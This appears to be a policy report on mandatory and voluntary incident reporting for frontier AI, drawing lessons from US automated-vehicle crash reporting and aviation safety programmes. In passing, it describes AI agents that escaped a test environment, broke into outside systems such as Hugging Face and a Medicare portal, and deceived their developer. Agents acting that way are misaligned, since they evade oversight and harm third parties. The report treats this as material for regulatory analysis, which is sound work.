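With a 10% chance of discovery and a $1 million fine, staying silent costs a company $100,000 on average when the duty to report is clear, but only about $34,000 when q is 34%. If reporting would cost the company $60,000 in legal fees, it would report in the first case and stay silent in the second, even though the fine and the chance of discovery are the same.

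The form makes a doubtful report even less attractive because the company has to explain why the incident qualifies. A company reporting under the fourth category would have to write that its own model had deceived it and that the episode showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Confidentiality keeps that statement from customers, but the state's attorney general may see it. In Illinois, the attorney general receives the report directly and also brings cases for fines. SB 53 also offers no safe harbour. A report on an escaped agent could reveal that the company broke its own published safety framework, a violation that carries the same maximum fine as failing to report.

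SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The ban could deter a company from lying in a report, but it would do little about a company that honestly reads an ambiguous test in its own favour and files no report.

Even if the breach had clearly qualified, the required report could have been only a few sentences long. According to Arnold and Llerena, it could have left out how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions and incentives the agents had, how long OpenAI took to notice, whether it had seen similar incidents before, and what it would change before restarting. They want agencies to have the power to investigate and to set by regulation what a report must contain, because officials often can't know which details they need until something serious has happened.

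### The two European duties

The EU AI Act treats models separately from the systems that companies build with them. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models, and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses systemic risk.

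Article 55 does not specify how many days a company has to report an incident. Independent experts set deadlines in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which a company can sign as one way to show that it complies with the article. Signatories commit to filing an initial report within a fixed time after learning that their model was involved: two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm.

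Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, generally to national authorities. A "serious incident" is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. According to Sidhu and colleagues, providers have two days to report disrupted infrastructure, ten to report a death and 15 to report any other serious incident.

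The European definition covers much more everyday harm than the American one. For example, if a hospital's high-risk AI system misread a scan and contributed to one patient's death, that would be a serious incident in Europe. In California it would fall outside all four categories unless the developer had lost control of the model. But Sidhu and colleagues point out that the European definition mostly covers harm that has already happened and leaves out near misses.

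The Hugging Face breach fits poorly into the Act's list of harms but better into the Code's category for cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident a day after linking the attack to its agents, so a five-day deadline would not have made it do so sooner, though it might have led OpenAI to give the AI Office a fuller account. OpenAI could also have questioned whether the Act applied, because the Act mainly governs models on the EU market and at least one of the two models was unreleased.

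European fines can be much larger. The Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, 3% is $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum for one violation. In the reporting condition, a fine that large could outweigh considerable legal doubt and even a lost contract, if the company thinks the Commission might find out.

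### What the Omnibus changed

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems but left model providers' duties in place.

| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports on models with systemic risk (Article 55) | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission fines for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
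| High-risk systems in areas such as biometrics, employment and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into products that EU safety law already covers | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates for high-risk systems. It is less clear whether the reporting duty in Article 73 was also postponed, because that article is in a different chapter from the requirements for high-risk systems. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), all provisions that the Omnibus did not postpone began to apply on 2 August 2026, which on a literal reading could include Article 73. In practice, a duty to report on high-risk systems probably has little effect until the rules that define those systems apply. In the meantime, a cautious company could use the Commission's draft guidance from September 2025 (A&O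 Shearman, *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*).

The Omnibus also changed who receives some reports. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the AI Office will be the only supervisor of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. The office will also receive serious incident reports. The same officials will therefore see reports about a model and about the products built on it. If incidents in Spain and Poland have a common cause, these officials are more likely to notice it than two national authorities that each have one report.

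### How much companies should have to report

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, wants mandatory reporting to stay narrow. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) proposes that companies report clearly defined, serious incidents to the government and share near misses and early warnings through voluntary channels.

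The Forum makes three main arguments for this split. A broad definition would bring in so many reports that officials could miss the serious ones. Companies would interpret a vague definition differently, which would make their reports hard to compare. Companies would also share fewer early warnings with each other if doing so could trigger a legal duty to report. The Forum also warns that deadlines that assume a company has already found the root cause would produce unreliable reports.

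The argument about volume depends on what counts as one report. OpenAI had notified about 100 organisations by October, and a small office could have read a report of a few lines on each. But OpenAI's review covered billions of runs. If the law required a report for every run with an unauthorised action, and one run in a million had one, every billion runs would produce 1,000 reports. A wide duty could work if companies could group similar events, but it would probably overwhelm an agency that received a separate report for each.

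A more basic problem is that the voluntary channel may not reach the overseer. In March 2025, the Forum's members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. By May 2026, they were piloting this among themselves, while the Forum was still exploring how to share with governments. The Forum reported "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies but did not say how many warnings were shared or give an example of one that prevented harm. A regulator can't rely on this channel to learn about near misses unless it receives the warnings too.

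In late May, before the Hugging Face attack, one of OpenAI's teams noticed behaviour that would have counted as an early warning under the Forum's approach. OpenAI could have chosen whether to share it. But OpenAI did not act on the warning itself, so it might well not have recognised it as something to send to competitors. A legal duty to report unexpected behaviour might have forced someone to look at it again, but only if OpenAI had first recognised the behaviour as reportable.

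Arnold and Llerena favour a wider duty, based on whether an event is likely to change what the government or the public understands about the risks. It would cover unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in fields such as hacking and biology, and failures of safety or security measures. It would also apply to models that a company uses only internally, since these tend to be more capable than public models and may have fewer safeguards.

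One weakness of their test is that a company would still have to judge what counts as unexpected or informative, and a company that had seen ten escapes might call the eleventh routine. Arnold and Llerena propose that an agency refine the categories by regulation, and they accept that some events will no longer need reporting once people understand them well.

Despite their different positions, both sides want confidentiality and enough time for analysis. Arnold and Llerena would let companies report many events, including ones like the Hugging Face breach, on a relaxed schedule, and would ask only for a brief notice when a full report would get in the way of fixing the problem. They would require more demanding disclosures only for the narrow categories in today's laws. This addresses part of the Forum's complaint, because a short notice about a near miss takes a company far less work than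 a full investigation report.

The remaining disagreement is about whether companies will volunteer early warnings. In 2026, OpenAI knew about the wiki posts for weeks and chose not to disclose them, which gives some support to the wider view. The Forum could fairly answer that its channel covers information for other developers, and that a promise of protection might have changed OpenAI's decision. An agency could help settle the matter by collecting both mandatory reports and voluntary warnings for a year, then comparing the voluntary warnings with incidents that audits or outside researchers later uncovered.

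### Reports that depend on an assessment

Some duties arise from a company's own research rather than from an incident. In all three states, large developers must regularly send the authorities a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. A company that assesses this risk superficially or not at all has less to report. Arnold and Llerena warn that such a duty gives companies a reason to skip assessments or make them less rigorous unless the law also sets minimum requirements. Polinsky and Shavell found the same incentive among manufacturers.

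SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model will get around oversight. A company that commits in its framework to a thorough assessment every quarter could be fined up to $1 million for skipping one. However, each company writes its own framework, and the statute lists the topics it must cover without specifying which tests to run or how good they must be. A company that commits to less can therefore comply more easily.

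The states also differ over who controls the timing. A developer in California can depart from the three-month default by informing Cal OES, while a developer in New York needs the office's agreement. New York's rule makes it harder for a company to schedule its summary for just after a risky project has ended.

Regular reports also remove a reason to rush assessments, according to Arnold and Llerena, who draw on work by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Companies that report on a fixed calendar don't have to finish an assessment before each release. Arnold and Llerena also suggest letting companies combine and anonymise their findings, so that the company that looks hardest for problems isn't penalised for finding them. That would make companies less reluctant to report, but would also stop officials from seeing which company needed attention. Illinois will add outside audits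 from 2028, which could show whether companies carried out the assessments they promised.

### Reports that stay in one office

A report to an agency that cannot act on it is useful only if the agency can pass it on, and the three states have different rules about sharing reports.

California's permission to share covers reports of critical safety incidents but not summaries of internal risk assessments, which SB 53 requires Cal OES to restrict to staff with a specific need to know. Illinois's law is similar. New York's law allows its office to send both kinds of document to other government bodies.

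Arnold and Llerena find these restrictions puzzling, because the assessments are among the most likely sources of information about national security. Suppose a developer's summary shows that an unreleased model can break into power stations without help. Illinois officials could do little about it, and state law gives them no express power to tell the federal agencies that could. A court might find that they had this power anyway, but a careful official might not want to share the information without clear authority.

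The restrictions make leaks less likely, which matters because a summary may describe weaknesses that nobody has fixed. Companies may also write less if they expect many readers. New York's approach still seems better, since its officials can weigh these risks in each case instead of having no clear authority to share.

None of the three laws requires a developer to notify an organisation that its model has harmed. If the Medicare break-in had been reportable in California, OpenAI would have had to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. That office could have told the federal government, which could have told Australia, but SB 53 would not have required either to do so. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger does not close this gap, because it applies only to a risk of death or serious injury and requires the developer to warn an authority rather than the affected organisation.

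Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with countries outside the EU with which they have confidentiality agreements, according to Arnold and Llerena. Under such an agreement, an American agency could learn from the Commission about an incident at an American company even if no state law required the company to report it.

### Federal rules and proposals

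General American laws require some AI companies to disclose some incidents. CNA describes three of the most relevant.

Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to tell people when a breach exposes certain kinds of their personal information, and federal statutes add similar duties in industries such as healthcare and finance. The FTC can take action against a company that deceives the public about the safety of its systems, for example by concealing known weaknesses.

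These laws protect investors, consumers and people whose data has leaked, but an AI agent can cause serious trouble without affecting any of them. The Medicare portal held no private data about individuals, so an ordinary data-breach law would not have required a notice even if the portal had been American. The securities rule depends on how much an event matters to the company's investors, who may lose nothing when an agent breaks into a small organisation's website. The four-day reporting period also starts only when the company decides that the incident is material, so the company itself determines whether it has to report, much as under SB 53. CNA concludes that a company which discovers alarming behaviour during testing may have no clear duty to disclose it.

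Federal lawmakers have proposed two ways to fill the gap. One bill would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour, including attempts to evade human oversight. Depending on its final wording, the bill could cover an AI system's escape from a test environment even if no one was hurt, so companies would not have to decide whether the escape showed an increased risk of catastrophe.

A proposal in the Senate would instead impose a "duty of care" on AI companies, requiring them to take reasonable steps to prevent their systems from causing harm. The Secretary of Commerce could ask for evidence that they had done so before anything went wrong, which would give companies a reason to keep good records. The duty would not ensure that officials heard about a particular incident, and it could make a company more reluctant to report one, since the report might be evidence that the company had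 not taken reasonable steps.

A federal reporting law could also reduce the number of incident reports that states receive. California may let developers comply with a designated federal reporting rule instead of its own if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict. The federal rule need not require developers to send any reports to California. New York would accept a similar substitute, but it requires developers to send copies of their federal reports to its office at the same time. If Congress passed such a law and California accepted the substitute, Cal OES might have to rely on the federal government to learn about incidents at companies based in California.

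## Crash reports from automated vehicles in the United States

Congress could draw on an existing rule if it created a federal duty to report AI incidents. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, has required companies to report certain crashes in which software was driving or helping to drive. One regulator therefore receives reports on large fleets of AI-driven machines, and five years of records show where information is lost before it reaches the agency.

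NHTSA issued the requirement as a Standing General Order. On 29 June 2021, it served the first version on 108 companies, including carmakers, robotics firms and ride-hailing businesses, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). By 2026, the order covered 106 companies.

The order covers two kinds of system. A "Level 2" driver-assistance system, such as Ford's BlueCruise, steers and controls speed, but a person must watch the road at all times. An automated driving system (Levels 3 to 5) does all the driving, at least in some conditions, such as in a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel.

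### Which crashes count

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the current rules. A company must consider reporting any crash on a public road if the vehicle's automated system was on at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended. The reporting deadline depends on what happened in the crash.

| What happened | Level 2 driver assistance | Automated driving system |
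|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle needed towing, but none of the above happened | No report | 5 days |
| Only property damage, probably above $1,000 | No report | 15th of the next month |
| Less damage, but the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report | 15th of the next month |
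| A near miss | No report | No report |

These tests are much easier to apply than California's definition of a critical safety incident. A company can tell whether an airbag deployed, and it doesn't have to decide whether the crash revealed a dangerous defect. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that the agency chose a broad and objective definition of "crash" to limit the need for subjective judgments.

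The reporting period starts when the company has "notice" of the crash. Notice means information from any source, including a news story, a customer complaint or a lawsuit, whether or not the company has verified it. A company therefore can't postpone the deadline by waiting to confirm what happened. It has to send what it knows and correct the report later.

A company that reports late, incompletely or falsely faces a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. A single report filed 180 days late could therefore cost a company about $5 million, five times California's maximum fine for one violation by a frontier developer. The order sets no penalty for the crash itself, although a report can lead to an investigation and a recall.

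NHTSA publishes most of each report. A company may ask it to withhold three items as confidential business information: the version of the automation system, whether the vehicle was in the conditions its designers intended, and the written narrative of the crash. The company has to bracket the passages of the narrative it wants withheld and justify the request.

NHTSA still reads the full text, so the redactions don't reduce what the regulator knows. But they can prevent researchers from reading the part that explains how a crash happened. State officials can't read the redacted passages either, because NHTSA says it isn't allowed to share them with state governments. Consumer Reports (2026), a product-testing organisation, argued that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely, if ever, be confidential.

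### How the order changed in 2025 and 2026

The third amendment, which took effect on 16 June 2025, relaxed several rules. Companies now have five days, rather than one, to report a death, a trip to hospital or a crash involving a vulnerable road user. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, the one-day rule forced companies to keep staff available at weekends and on holidays, while the agency often did not begin its own follow-up until several days later. Most companies also contacted NHTSA directly about especially serious crashes.

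The amendment also ended reports of Level 2 crashes that qualified only because a vehicle needed towing, and of many minor collisions in which another driver hit an automated vehicle. NHTSA expects the annual paperwork to fall from 31,319 hours to 19,208.

Two of the cuts to reporting requirements removed useful checks. Companies previously had to file every month, even if only to confirm that they had nothing to report, so hiding a crash meant making a false statement. Now a company can send nothing, and NHTSA can't tell from its silence whether it had no crashes or failed to report them.

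Several companies used to report the same crash, for example the developer of the driving software and the operator of the car. One report is now usually enough. NHTSA said duplicates had little investigative value and sometimes caused confusion. But it could have compared the two companies' lists to estimate roughly how many crashes went unreported, using the capture-recapture method that ecologists use to estimate fish populations.

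In 2026, NHTSA asked for approval to keep collecting the reports for another three years. It received 14 public comments, four of them from the same person, and most were supportive. In a draft comment, AAMVA, which represents state motor-vehicle agencies, called the order the only mandatory mechanism of its kind now operating.

In May, NHTSA decided to leave the rules unchanged. It refused requests to collect data on mileage and near misses, mainly because of the extra work for companies. It also rejected independent verification of reports, arguing that this would delay them. The agency plans to make the order a permanent regulation. Without a new rule or an extension, the reporting duty will end in April 2028.

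### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

A company can report a crash on time and still omit the most important fact. On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The Cruise car also hit her. According to Cruise, its system classified the collision as a side impact rather than a frontal one, and the car then dragged her forward about 20 feet.

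The car's cameras recorded the dragging, so Cruise had the evidence. Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what staff had known and what they had told officials. The firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents, according to *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* (Rogerson, 2024). Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise's meetings with officials on 3 October.

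At those meetings, Cruise staff played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that showed the dragging. Regulators received only part of it because of "internet connectivity issues", according to Electrek's *Here's what happened at Cruise after the pedestrian dragging incident* (2024). Cruise staff did not tell them what the rest showed. ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* quotes Quinn Emanuel's finding that the company kept sharing incomplete facts and video after the full facts had emerged.

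California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped. It learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October, ten days after the meeting.

| Agency | What Cruise left out | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV | Staff did not mention the dragging at the meeting on 3 October | Suspension of Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023 |
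| California Public Utilities Commission | Cruise's first account omitted the dragging | Suspension of its permit, then a $112,500 settlement in 2024 |
| NHTSA | Staff did not mention the dragging, and Cruise's first written reports under the order omitted it | A $1.5 million penalty in a consent order in September 2024 |
| US Department of Justice | Prosecutors based their case on the false report to NHTSA | A $500,000 fine in a deferred prosecution agreement in November 2024 |

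A consent order is a settlement in which a company accepts a penalty and conditions. In a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors postpone a criminal case while the company meets their terms. The Securities and Exchange Commission also opened an investigation, according to Smart Cities Dive.

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise's leaders or employees had intended to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" mentality. SiliconANGLE reported the finding on intent in *No intentional deception found in Cruise's handling of October accident* (2024). But in its later agreement with prosecutors, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. Quinn Emanuel was working for the companies whose conduct was in question, so its view of their motives deserves less weight than its detailed account of who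 knew what.

### What concealment cost Cruise

The three payments came to about $2.1 million, but the permits were worth far more. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide, and in December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, in which it had invested more than $10 billion. GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, so the concealment was at most one of the causes.

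Self Drive News' *Cruise incident report analysis* attributes the DMV's suspension to Cruise's failure to disclose details, but the DMV had also concluded that the cars were unsafe. Cruise might therefore have lost its permits and had to recall its cars even if it had described the dragging on the first day. Early disclosure would still have spared it the penalties for the false report and preserved more of the regulators' trust.

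Even a slightly better chance of keeping its permits could have mattered more to Cruise than the fines. Suppose the suspension cost the company $100 million and a full account would have cut the chance of suspension from 100% to 80%. A full account would then have saved Cruise $20 million on average, almost ten times the three payments combined.

Under the reporting condition, a company benefits from staying silent only if discovery is sufficiently unlikely or the penalty for concealment is small. Here the penalty was not small, and discovery was likely because rescuers had found the woman under the car and Cruise had already tried to show officials the video. A deliberate cover-up was therefore unlikely to benefit Cruise, although people under pressure may misjudge the risk or hope that nobody will ask.

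### Tesla's late reports

Tesla's case concerned the timing of reports. On 19 August 2025, NHTSA opened an "audit query", an inquiry into whether a company is meeting its legal duties (NHTSA, *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements*, 2025).

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) identified numerous Tesla reports of crashes that had occurred several months or more earlier. Most of those crashes fell under rules that required a report within one or five days of Tesla receiving notice of the crash. Tesla submitted many of the late reports in a single batch and others on a rolling basis (NHTSA, 2025).

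Tesla attributed the delay to a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed. Shepardson (2025) reports in *US probing delays in Tesla crash reports involving driver assistance systems* that NHTSA set out to examine the cause and extent of the delays and Tesla's remedy. NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) on 25 September and another letter with the same reference on 10 October, so the inquiry was still open then.

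Whether Tesla broke the rules depends partly on whether the crash data reached its servers. If the data never left the car, and nobody told Tesla about the crash in another way, the company had no notice and its deadline had not started. If the data reached the servers but went unread, the deadline probably had started, because the order counts electronic reports from vehicles as notice.

The batch fits Tesla's explanation well, since a company that repaired a fault could find a backlog and submit it all at once. The rolling reports fit less well, though a gradual review of old records could explain them. Server logs showing when each crash message arrived would settle much of the question. If most messages arrived promptly, the delay came from Tesla's handling of them rather than from the cars.

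### Why Tesla reports so many crashes

Tesla also files most of the reports on Level 2 systems. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate carmakers, counted the reports from July 2021 to December 2025 (NTSB, 2026).

| Carmaker | Level 2 reports |
|---|---|
| Tesla | 2,439 |
| Second-highest carmaker | 99 |
| Third-highest carmaker | 60 |
| Eight other carmakers | 10 to 31 each |
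| Nine other carmakers | Fewer than 10 each |

Ford's total is 31 on NHTSA's website but 35 in the archived data, possibly because NHTSA decided that some of the reports were unnecessary.

Tesla's reports make up about 85% of the total, which implies roughly 2,870 reports from all carmakers over four and a half years. NHTSA expects more in future, and estimates that each year it will receive 3,704 first reports on Level 2 crashes and 5,425 on crashes of automated driving systems. The second figure includes 2,615 less serious crashes that Level 2 manufacturers would not have to report, so comparing the two totals does little to show which type of system is safer.

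Tesla's share is also weak evidence of its relative safety, because the company can detect more crashes. It learned of 83% of its reported crashes through telematics, the telemetry a vehicle sends wirelessly. NTSB's percentages imply that the other carmakers together learned of only about a quarter of theirs this way.

Without the crashes that carmakers discovered through telematics, Tesla's share falls from 85% to a little over half. The lower figure probably understates Tesla's share, because some of its customers would have complained if their cars had not already alerted the company. Still, the drop suggests that better detection explains much of the gap.

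### The crashes Ford did not know about

Weaker telemetry can miss fatal crashes, as two cases show. On 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in BlueCruise mode hit a stationary car in San Antonio, Texas, killing the stationary car's driver. Ford learned of the crash 13 days later, when staff saw a post by the Mach-E's driver on an owners' forum. It reported the crash to NHTSA the next day.

Eight days after the San Antonio crash, another Mach-E hit stationary cars in Philadelphia and killed two people. Ford learned about it roughly a month later, when NTSB investigators contacted the company.

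Ford already had data from one of its programmes showing the Philadelphia car in hands-free mode 23 seconds before impact. The car's emergency-call feature also worked, but the crash data it sent to Ford did not show whether BlueCruise was on. Ford had designed its telematics to evaluate how the system performed, and the telematics data did not include direct signs of a crash, such as an airbag deploying.

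Ford's deadline for reporting a crash ran from the day it heard about the crash, so a crash could go unreported for weeks without Ford missing the deadline. Tesla, which had much better telemetry, was investigated over late reports of crashes that a carmaker with worse telemetry might never have discovered. This gives manufacturers a reason not to build systems that would detect reportable crashes. The incentive doesn't show that Ford chose its design to avoid reporting, and Ford also had safety reasons to want the data.

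The NTSB concluded that NHTSA's database probably misses Level 2 crashes. The number missed could be large, since 54% of 2023 models from nine major carmakers had the lane-centring technology that Level 2 systems use. But that percentage isn't enough to calculate the number, which also depends on how often drivers use the technology and how often they crash while using it.

The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) recommended that NHTSA require new Level 2 cars to alert their manufacturer automatically after a reportable crash, much as automatic monitors report factory pollution. Consumer Reports proposed requiring any manufacturer technically able to receive data or monitor its vehicles to identify and report incidents.

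NHTSA kept its existing definition of notice in May 2026, noting that it already covers information from any source. A company therefore cannot ignore a crash just because it learned of it through a complaint rather than telematics, but the definition does not cover crashes the company never learns about.

### The missing miles

Even if every carmaker detected every crash, the reports would not show whose cars have the highest crash rate per vehicle or per mile. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that companies don't have to submit the number of vehicles they have made or operate, or the miles those vehicles have travelled.

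NHTSA defends this by saying that the order is an early-warning system rather than a way to rank technologies. The agency can ask a company for mileage once an investigation begins. This approach is reasonable if the aim is to find a particular defect. For example, five crashes in which the same system failed to detect a stopped lorry would justify an inquiry however far the cars had driven.

But crash rates per mile can also help with early warning. If reports about one system double in a year, NHTSA needs to know whether the cars using it drove twice as far or became more dangerous. When NHTSA requests mileage case by case, it can find out only after officials have decided that the increase looks suspicious.

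Crash reports are likely to be more complete for robotaxis than for privately owned cars. Automated driving systems usually have more sensors and better data recording, and a company that operates its own fleet doesn't have to wait for an owner to complain. Outsiders who want a crash rate still have to find the mileage elsewhere and check that it covers the same vehicles, roads and period as the reports.

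### What the order achieved

Before 2021, NHTSA's main early-warning rules required only quarterly reports, which covered a limited set of deaths and injuries and did not identify vehicles with automated systems. The order requires companies to report a serious crash within days of learning about it. NHTSA says the Level 2 reports have informed "numerous" investigations and given it information it could act on.

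NHTSA did not name a recall that resulted from those reports or measure whether the order had reduced crashes. The evidence therefore supports only the claim that the agency now hears about more crashes, and sooner, than it did under the old rules.

The order also makes it easier for NHTSA to bring a case against a company that conceals something. The agency could penalise Cruise for leaving the dragging out of its reports, and did not first have to prove that the car had a safety defect.

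NHTSA checks whether companies are reporting crashes by looking at police reports, news stories and consumer complaints. A serious crash usually leaves a damaged vehicle, an injured person or a witness, so the agency has a good chance of hearing about it from someone other than the company. But an AI agent that logs in with a stolen password may leave only a line in a company's logs, so an AI regulator that copied NHTSA's order would need another independent source to take the place of police reports.

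## Confidential and non-punitive reporting in aviation

A flight that passes too low over a mountain but lands safely leaves no wreckage, so the authorities may hear of it only if the crew or a controller tells them. Since 1976, the United States has encouraged people in aviation to report such events by keeping their names secret and waiving some penalties.

The policy followed the crash of TWA Flight 514 on 1 December 1974. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early on the approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

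### From the cockpit to NASA and back

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates American aviation and can fine pilots or suspend their licences. It recognised that this role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program", according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA). The FAA therefore paid NASA, which has no power over pilots, to run the program, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

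NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026) includes one pilot's account of a typical minor violation. The pilot was flying alone up the Californian coast, called controllers at least four times without an answer, descended to stay below the controlled airspace around Monterey, and then strayed into its core for about a minute.

A pilot can report a safety event by describing it on a standard form and sending the form to NASA. Controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and anyone else can do the same, according to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). NASA stamps the date on the part of the form that carries the reporter's name and returns that part to the reporter. The reporter can then prove when the report arrived, although NASA no longer has a record of who sent it.

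An analyst who specialises in that branch of aviation removes anything else that could identify the reporter. Published accounts often replace an airport's name with "ZZZ", but the analyst can keep a place name when the place is the problem. The Monterey account, for example, identifies the stretch of coast where the pilot had found radio reception poor for many years.

If a report suggests a hazard, NASA sends an alert to an organisation with the authority to correct it. NASA also publishes selected reports in a database and a monthly newsletter, so pilots can learn from mistakes at other airlines. But NASA cannot order anyone to act. In the same newsletter as the Monterey account, a controller described two aircraft on a collision course near Teterboro Airport in New Jersey and wrote that controllers had been "screaming about this for years".

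### When a report waives the penalty

The FAA might still learn about the Monterey flight from radar. It could then find that the pilot had broken the rules, but a timely report to NASA would prevent a fine or suspension under four conditions, which Rotor & Wing International listed in 2016:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competence.
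- The FAA had not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they reported the event to NASA within ten days.

The ten-day period starts when the person knew, or should have known, about the problem. AOPA explains that pilots sometimes first heard of a violation when an inspector called several weeks after the flight, which was too late to report it under the older rule.

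The waiver removes the punishment, but the finding of a violation stays in the person's FAA file, according to DOM Magazine's *Changes To The Aviation Safety Reporting Program Increase Opportunities For Mechanics*. A pilot who receives the waiver once would therefore be ineligible for another if the FAA found a second violation within five years.

This arrangement differs from the discounts for confession in economists' models because the FAA does not learn from the report who broke the rule. Filing a report does not change the chance of discovery, but it lowers the penalty if the FAA discovers the violation another way. Even a pilot who thinks the FAA will probably never notice has a reason to spend half an hour on the form. The exceptions are reports of accidents and crimes, which NASA passes to the authorities without removing the name.

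### Why the reports cannot give an accident rate

NASA received 11,992 reports in June 2026 and issued 35 alerts. Since 1976, it has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, or about one alert for every 280 reports.

The June figure was 36% higher than February's 8,846, but June has two more days, airlines may have flown more, and people may have reported a larger share of events. NASA knows neither the number of events nor the share that people report, so the increase does not show that flying became more dangerous.

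Even the number of reports per flight would not measure the number of errors per flight. Two pilots and a controller may also report the same event separately. The waiver attracts people who fear an FAA penalty, so the database probably overrepresents mistakes that could lead to one. NASA warns that it does not verify the reports.

A fall in reports is just as hard to interpret. The Air Charter Safety Foundation runs a separate reporting programme, which received 210 reports in January 2025 and 146 in June. The foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) suggests that winter weather, better compliance and training could explain the decline, but so could lower participation.

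AI incident counts have the same weakness. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites 362 entries in the AI Incident Database for 2025, up from 233 in 2024. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points out that such counts cannot be used to tell whether systems are more harmful or more widely deployed.

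ASRS is much better at finding particular hazards. NASA says its reports contributed to the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981, which bans non-essential activity in the cockpit during critical phases of flight. But NASA concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

### Denmark's change in the law

In 2000, Danish air traffic controllers were not reporting some losses of separation, in which two aircraft come closer than the rules allow, because they feared punishment. The chairman of their association described the problem on prime-time television. Parliament asked the industry to explain, and passed a new law the following year.

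The law made reporting compulsory but protected those who complied. According to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), a controller who reports within 72 hours is immune from prosecution and discipline for the event, unless it involved an accident, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Failing to report or revealing a reporter's identity can bring a fine.

The duty to report also covers pilots, who may witness a controller's mistake. If a pilot reports one, the controller keeps immunity only by reporting it too. Silence is therefore riskier for controllers, because the authorities may hear about the mistake anyway.

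Naviair, the Danish air traffic control provider, received about 15 reports in the year before reporting became confidential and non-punitive and 980 in the first year after, according to GAIN Working Group E, an international aviation safety group. Reported losses of separation rose much less, from 15 to between 40 and 50.

The second comparison is more useful because it counts the same kind of event. Most of the 65-fold increase in the total came from lesser events that controllers had rarely or never reported. If the true number of separation losses stayed the same, controllers had previously reported no more than about a third of them, and at least 25 to 35 a year had gone unreported. The unreported number could have been higher, since controllers may not have reported every loss even under the new law.

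Pilots were already reporting more before the reform, and their reporting increased less after it. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) puts the increase in their reports on flight operations at more than 75%. The system received 3,617 reports in total in 2002, about 24% of them on air traffic.

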